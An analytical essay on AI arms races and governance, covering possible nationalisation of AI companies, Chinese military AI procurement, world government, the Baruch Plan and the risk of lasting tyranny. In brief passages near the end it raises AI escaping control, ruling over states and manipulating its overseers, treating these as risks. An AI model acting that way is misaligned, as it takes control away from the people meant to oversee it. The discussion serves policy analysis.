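The dispute made nationalisation a practical question. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if AI is as powerful as its makers say, no government will let a private company dictate how its armed forces use it, just as none would let a company dictate the use of nuclear weapons. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warned that technology companies risked being nationalised if they took away people's jobs and refused to help the military. Altman said in an online Q&A that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build AGI, though this seemed unlikely on the current path.

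There is a serious democratic argument for public ownership. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and nobody elected Amodei to decide how much surveillance is too much. If an AI could overpower every army, its owner would have a power that democracies have never knowingly left to a private owner.

Opponents can point to the same dispute, since one of the two uses that Anthropic refused was the mass surveillance of Americans. If the government had owned the company, nobody outside the government could have refused, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement. Courts and Congress could still object, but they would have less information about a classified project. I think the case for public control is strongest where it rests on law that binds both the government and the company, which neither ownership nor a contract provides by itself.

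Buying a frontier company would also be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, more than the $350 billion the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation. The purchase would not guarantee that the staff stayed, either. During the dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic, their competitor, had set. Some of them would surely resign from a military laboratory. In 2018 a protest by thousands of employees led Google to give up its work on Maven, and the Pentagon found other contractors.

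The government can currently get most of what it wants as a customer, so outright nationalisation looks unlikely unless leaders come to believe that one company is close to a decisive advance.

### China's armed forces as a customer

The Chinese military also buys much of its AI from civilian suppliers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied the military's public contracts twice. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private companies founded since 2010. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military was.

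For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winning organisations. Of the 338 that won more than one contract, about three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", firms and institutions outside the old state-owned defence industry. State-owned defence groups and research institutes remained prominent among the biggest winners, so civilian firms have widened the military's choice of suppliers without replacing the old ones.

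Universities do part of the work. Analysts call seven of them, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, the "Seven Sons of National Defence" because of their long-standing ties to the defence industry. The military also has strong institutions of its own, such as the National University of Defense Technology, which developed Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. Tianhe-2 shows that a military laboratory can lead the world in computing when the state provides the money and parts.

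With large AI models, however, the Chinese military has followed civilians. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. In 2025 Reuters found that a growing number of military tenders mentioned DeepSeek. Downloadable models suit an army because it can run them on its own machines and no supplier can set conditions or switch them off. They also reduce its need to train a frontier model itself.

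These studies cover only contracts that the military made public, and it would not advertise a secret superintelligence project. Most of the contracts are also small purchases for particular tasks, so they are better evidence of how China uses AI than of who would build its most powerful system. If the Chinese government wanted a company's model, it would face fewer obstacles than Hegseth did. A 2010 law on national defence mobilisation lets it requisition civilian resources in an emergency, and no Chinese company could expect a court to suspend the order.

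## Whether political unification would remove the pressure

A government can regulate or take over its own AI companies, but no higher authority can do the same to governments. If states race because nobody protects them from each other, a single authority with a monopoly of force over all of them would remove their reason to race.

Tomasik pointed to the United States, where Texas and California each have a National Guard but neither buys missiles for fear of the other. He hoped that nationalism, which has united people into countries, might one day unite the world. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. But he warned against relying on a world government, and he wanted forms of arms control that would work with today's states.

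American history also supplies a counterexample, because the common government prevented an arms race between the states only as long as they accepted it. Eleven southern states left the Union in 1860 and 1861. By the summer of 1861 the Confederates were rebuilding a salvaged frigate as an ironclad warship, and the Union hurried to finish one of its own, the *Monitor*. The two ships fought in March 1862, less than a year after the war began.

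States can also avoid arms races without a common government. Britain and France fought each other for centuries and both have nuclear weapons, but neither now arms against the other. This is some evidence that separate states can stop fearing each other, although Britain and France have not yet had to trust each other with superintelligence.

### Degrees of union

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as anything that can prevent all threats to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Any singleton could solve problems that separate states fail to solve, including arms races. It need not be a world government, and even a world without a ruler might qualify if its societies all shared the same values or if everybody obeyed a moral code that required favouring others who obeyed it. A government of the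 whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, presumably because it might still have to compete with them.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud worried that a world government could become a tyranny, so he proposed a looser security system in which states would accept intrusive inspections and cooperate militarily but keep their own laws and customs. He thought states could set this up much more easily in peacetime than during an arms race. But the only natural supporters of arms control are people who are afraid of war, and there are few of them in peacetime.

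In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will form whether or not anybody plans it. Countries would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own economies, politics and even armies, and those armies might carry out the world state's decisions much as NATO members' forces act together.

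Wendt expects two things to push states towards unification. The first is fear, which leads them to seek better weapons and so makes war more destructive. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, he argues that artillery helped late medieval kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories, and that nuclear missiles have now made states themselves fragile. The second is that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and recognition is secure only if somebody can enforce it. Wendt therefore thinks a conqueror who refused to recognise the conquered would eventually face revolts. The Qin dynasty, for example, defeated the last of its Chinese rivals in 221 BC and fell to rebels about fifteen years later.

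Wendt thinks fear alone would not be enough to unify states, because nuclear-armed states deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. If superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, that objection would be much weaker, and the case for a common authority would be stronger than when he wrote.

Wendt's timing is a bigger problem. He guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, and he cited an estimate that the number of independent communities fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to fewer than 200 today. The number halved every 260 years or so on average, and at that pace it would take roughly another 2,000 years to get from 200 to one. It also rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt counts this as support for his theory, since nations need recognition before they will willingly merge, but a theory that both mergers and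 break-ups support is hard to test. Even if a world state does emerge within a century, superintelligence could easily come first.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) found that mainstream scholars were again discussing world government. Some imagined a formal world state and others a much looser system. The difference matters for an arms race because it determines who commands the armed forces.

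| Degree of union | Who commands armed force | What could restart a race |
|---|---|---|
| Collective security | Each state, which promises to defend the others | A state breaks its promise or leaves |
| An authority over AI and major weapons only | The authority for those, and states for the rest | A state hides a project or seizes the authority's equipment |
| A federation with regional forces | A common government, at least in wartime | A region secedes |
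| A single state with one army | One government | Part of the government turns on the rest |

If Gubrud was right that separate armed forces are enough to start an arms race, a world state that kept national armies would reduce the danger without removing it.

### The Baruch Plan

States came closest to putting a decisive weapon under one authority in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. An American committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a panel under David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop states from cheating, because peaceful and military programmes used much the same materials and plants. It proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. A state caught running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The body would also spread its plants among many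 countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. It added swift punishment for violators that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages and after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and settle the controls only afterwards. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto, since the United States and its friends had most of the votes. It also objected to foreigners inspecting and running Soviet industry while the Americans still had the bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet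 Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and it was never carried out.

Acheson feared that Baruch's additions would make Soviet agreement almost impossible. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he would probably have wanted the bomb whatever the plan said. The Americans also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. They feared that the Soviet Union would cheat once the United States had disarmed, and the Soviets feared that the United States would always find a reason to delay disarming.

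Wendt, following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, explains that it makes sense to obey an authority that already exists, because it can punish anyone who doesn't. Before it exists, whoever disarms first can rely only on the others' promises. A working atomic authority might have overcome the distrust between the Americans and the Soviets, but to create one they would have had to get past that distrust without its help.

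Several writers have proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI modelled on these plans, and Rendall and colleagues think it would face some of the same obstacles. It would be easier to agree on in one way, because no state has superintelligence yet, so none would have to give it up, though the United States would be surrendering a lead. It would be harder to run, because an authority that owned every large collection of advanced chips would also control machines that companies and hospitals need, whereas uranium had few other uses in 1946.

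### Competition under one government

American AI companies race each other even though they are subject to a common government with far more force than any of them. Tomasik notes that companies compete partly because antitrust laws are meant to ensure that they do. A world government that kept such laws would deliberately preserve competition between AI companies.

AI developers can be motivated by distrust of one another as well as by profit. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) describes a memo that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sent to Elon Musk in 2017, when the three were running OpenAI with Sam Altman. They warned against letting Musk "become a dictator if you chose to", and mentioned his own fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create a dictatorship with AGI. Police and courts already protected all of them from ordinary violence, but would offer little protection against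 an AGI that could overpower the police. Distrust like that between states can therefore arise within one country if people expect AGI to be stronger than their government.

A common government can still change how companies compete. Since 1938 American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. They still race to be first, but they can't win by skipping the safety tests. A world government could regulate AI in the same way. Opponents could no longer argue, as the Trump administration does, that the rules would let foreign competitors gain ground. Companies could still lobby for looser rules.

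Prestige would remain a motive after unification too. Britain had no reason to fear an American attack in 1946, yet its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on a British atomic bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". His American counterpart had just talked down to him in a meeting. Former great powers that had become provinces of a world state might want their own superhuman AI for similar reasons.

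Armed services within a state also compete with each other. In 1949 the US defence secretary cancelled the Navy's new aircraft carrier while the Air Force went on buying long-range bombers, and the admirals publicly attacked the decision. Each service wanted the job of delivering nuclear weapons. By 1960 their separate war plans aimed bombs at many of the same targets. This rivalry left the United States with more weapons than it needed, but fear of being conquered by the Air Force never made the Navy hurry. Competition between a world government's agencies could also lead them to build AI wastefully, though they would find the budget harder to justify without a foreign threat.

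These motives are probably easier to control than fear between states. A company that comes second may lose its investors' money, but its employees do not expect to come under foreign rule, and a government can order all the competitors to slow down at once. In the game-theoretic models, full unification would bring enmity between states close to zero. So a common government could make the competition much safer if it remained stronger than the competitors.

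### Keeping the monopoly

A world government would still have enemies. Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, and a region that wanted to secede, or a general who wanted to take over, would have an obvious use for superhuman AI. Wendt says a world state would treat rebellion as a crime and be strong enough to prevent secession. If superhuman AI is decisive, the world state could be sure of that strength only by stopping everyone else from building it or by having a better system itself.

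Stopping everyone else would become harder as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed to develop superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will probably be able to develop it on widely accessible hardware in the long run. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 100 in ten years, which would fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors would then have to monitor small businesses and private homes, or the authority might decide it needed its own superintelligence to do the monitoring.

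Unification might delay military superintelligence rather than prevent it. The delay would be valuable, because an authority with no close rival could spend years on testing. But it would have to trust its surveillance. If it suspected that rebels had a hidden project, it would be in much the same position as the United States in 1942, which was racing to build an atomic bomb without knowing how much progress Germany had made.

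Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could give a state so much surveillance power that it becomes despotic, or strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy. A world authority trying to avoid the second danger would be drawn towards the first, since the obvious way to find hidden AI projects is to watch everybody.

### The transition

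The process of uniting many governments into one could also cause a race. During German unification, for example, Prussia and Austria fought in 1866 over which of them would lead the German states, and Bavaria took Austria's side. Prussia and Bavaria joined a single empire in 1871 and never fought each other again, even though Bavaria kept its own army in peacetime. But unification also helped to start a naval race with Britain, because the empire was far stronger than Prussia had been and began building a fleet in 1898.

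Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the United States has 50 per cent of the world's computing power, China has 30 and the rest of the world has 20 (invented figures). If the United States formed a union with the rest, China would face a rival with 70 per cent. If China did so instead, it would draw level with the United States. Either way, the state left out would have a reason to hurry before the union could pool its resources. Wendt accepts that smaller states might merge into new great powers and perhaps set off arms races. He expects the danger to persuade the existing great powers to accept a common authority eventually, but a race to superintelligence might be over before they did.

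Superhuman AI could also unify states by letting one disarm the rest. Shulman and Armstrong think this would take far fewer lives and far less money than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945. Gubrud thought a state that won a race to molecular manufacturing would have at most a few years to choose between imposing a world order and facing equally armed rivals, but he doubted any state would get that far ahead.

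The prospect of unification could intensify the rivalry, which undermines it as a remedy. An American official who believed that only a world government could end the race would presumably prefer one based on American values, and a Chinese official would prefer one based on Chinese values, so each would have another reason to win. That reason would grow stronger as the case for unification became more persuasive, because deciding its terms would become more valuable.

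Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky when its opponents have significant power, though he says the same of some attempts to prevent one. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) suggests that an AI singleton might end war, or might set off a war between those who had one and those still trying to build one. By Bostrom's definition, a finished singleton could defeat any challenger, so the danger would be greatest just before it was finished, when its enemies could still hope to stop it.

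Rendall and colleagues add that the AI might escape control and rule over states itself. Rivalry between states would then end, but no state would have gained the security it sought.

A voluntary union would avoid much of this danger, but states have usually moved toward one only after a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at even a limited world government, both grew out of world wars. A serious accident with AI might create similar support for a common authority, if enough people survived it and still controlled the technology.

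### The danger of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan considers world government more dangerous than many of the risks it is meant to prevent. In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on succession, because a new leader may not share the old one's convictions. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to their influence or fall dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because there would be no free countries to compete with or foreign ideas to keep out.

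According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan found that past totalitarian regimes ended through foreign defeat, as in Nazi Germany, or a change of leader, as in the Soviet Union's partial relaxation after Stalin's death in 1953. A world government would rule out foreign defeat. Superhuman AI might also remove the problem of succession, since it could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

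Caplan put the chance at 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He said on Econlib (2008) that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork. It is an estimate across all futures, including those in which no world government ever forms. If the chance of one forming were 20 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that it would become a lasting tyranny would be 25 per cent, which is a very high risk to accept in order to end an arms race.

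AI would make such a tyranny cheaper to run. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. A world government with the same ratio would need about 46 million employees and would have to keep them all loyal. Software could do most of that work, leaving the government far fewer people to pay and keep loyal.

Bostrom also worries about relying on a single world authority, or "singleton". If one state ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton would remove these checks unless it deliberately preserved some variety. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable, whether it was good or bad.

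Self-interest might restrain even a tyrant. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies an old economic argument to an AI that seeks to take what people produce. Suppose people produce 100 when the ruler takes half, but only 20 when it takes nine-tenths. The ruler gets 50 in the first case and 18 in the second, so a ruler that intends to stay has a reason to be moderate. If people can flee to a rival, the ruler has to treat them better still. The argument therefore offers some reassurance about a single ruler, but it suggests that people would be better off with several. It also assumes that the ruler needs what people produce, which a superintelligence with its own robots might not.

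80,000 Hours also recognises that totalitarians could capture institutions governments created to control dangerous technologies. It does not consider this particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. After unification, however, there would be no other states to resist it.

### Federal limits and a narrower authority

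Wendt replies that citizens of large democracies are already far removed from their rulers, and these states haven't become despotic. A world state could leave most decisions to local governments, and he thinks people would keep struggling against one that refused to treat them as equals. He also asks whether the present system is any less despotic, since the families of civilians killed abroad by American forces can't vote the American government out of office.

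That is a fair criticism of the present system, but Wendt's confidence that tyranny would be unstable depends on people being able to resist it, and they might not be able to resist an army of obedient robots. Any limits on a world government would therefore have to take effect before it had such an army.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney proposes an alternative to both anarchy and a central ruler, in which the members of a system bind each other so that none can dominate. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, while the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. This arrangement lasted more than seventy years, which is good evidence that armed members can restrain each other without a powerful centre. It ended in war when the states could no longer agree about slavery.

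Mutual restraint over a superintelligence might mean that no government could give it an important order alone. Suppose that five regions share control and decide independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified order and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. If all five must agree, an abusive order will almost never pass, but a justified one will pass only 59 per cent of the time. If three are enough, a justified order will pass 99 per cent of the time and an abusive one slightly less than 1 per cent.

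The calculation assumes that the regions decide independently. In 1946 the Soviet government kept its veto because it expected the other members to vote with the United States. A superintelligence might also manipulate the people who were supposed to control it. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. Even if voting rules restrained the governments that shared such a machine, they would do little to restrain the machine itself.

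The most modest proposal is an authority over dangerous technology alone. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, calls for a global body to regulate genetic, molecular and information technologies, though he acknowledges major political obstacles. States could keep their own taxes, schools and courts. A state loses its reason to race once it is confident that nobody else is building superintelligence, and it can have that confidence without sharing a government with its rivals. The claim that the pressure must last until the world unites politically is therefore too strong.

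Even an authority with a narrow purpose might need a great deal of power. To enforce its rules against the United States or China, it would need overwhelming force, either its own or supplied by other states. Relying on other states would make it little more than a collective security pact, which its members could abandon. An authority with its own force might not keep to its original purpose. The American federal government spent about 2 per cent of national output in 1913 and spends more than 20 per cent today, largely because voters and Congress kept giving it new tasks.

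The effect of political unification would depend heavily on whether the authority could build superintelligence itself. Under the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, a country that seized an atomic plant would still have needed time to turn its output into weapons, giving the others time to respond, but a country that seized a finished superintelligence might be able to use it immediately. An authority that only kept others from building superintelligence would be less dangerous if captured, but it would lack what might be the best tool for finding violators.
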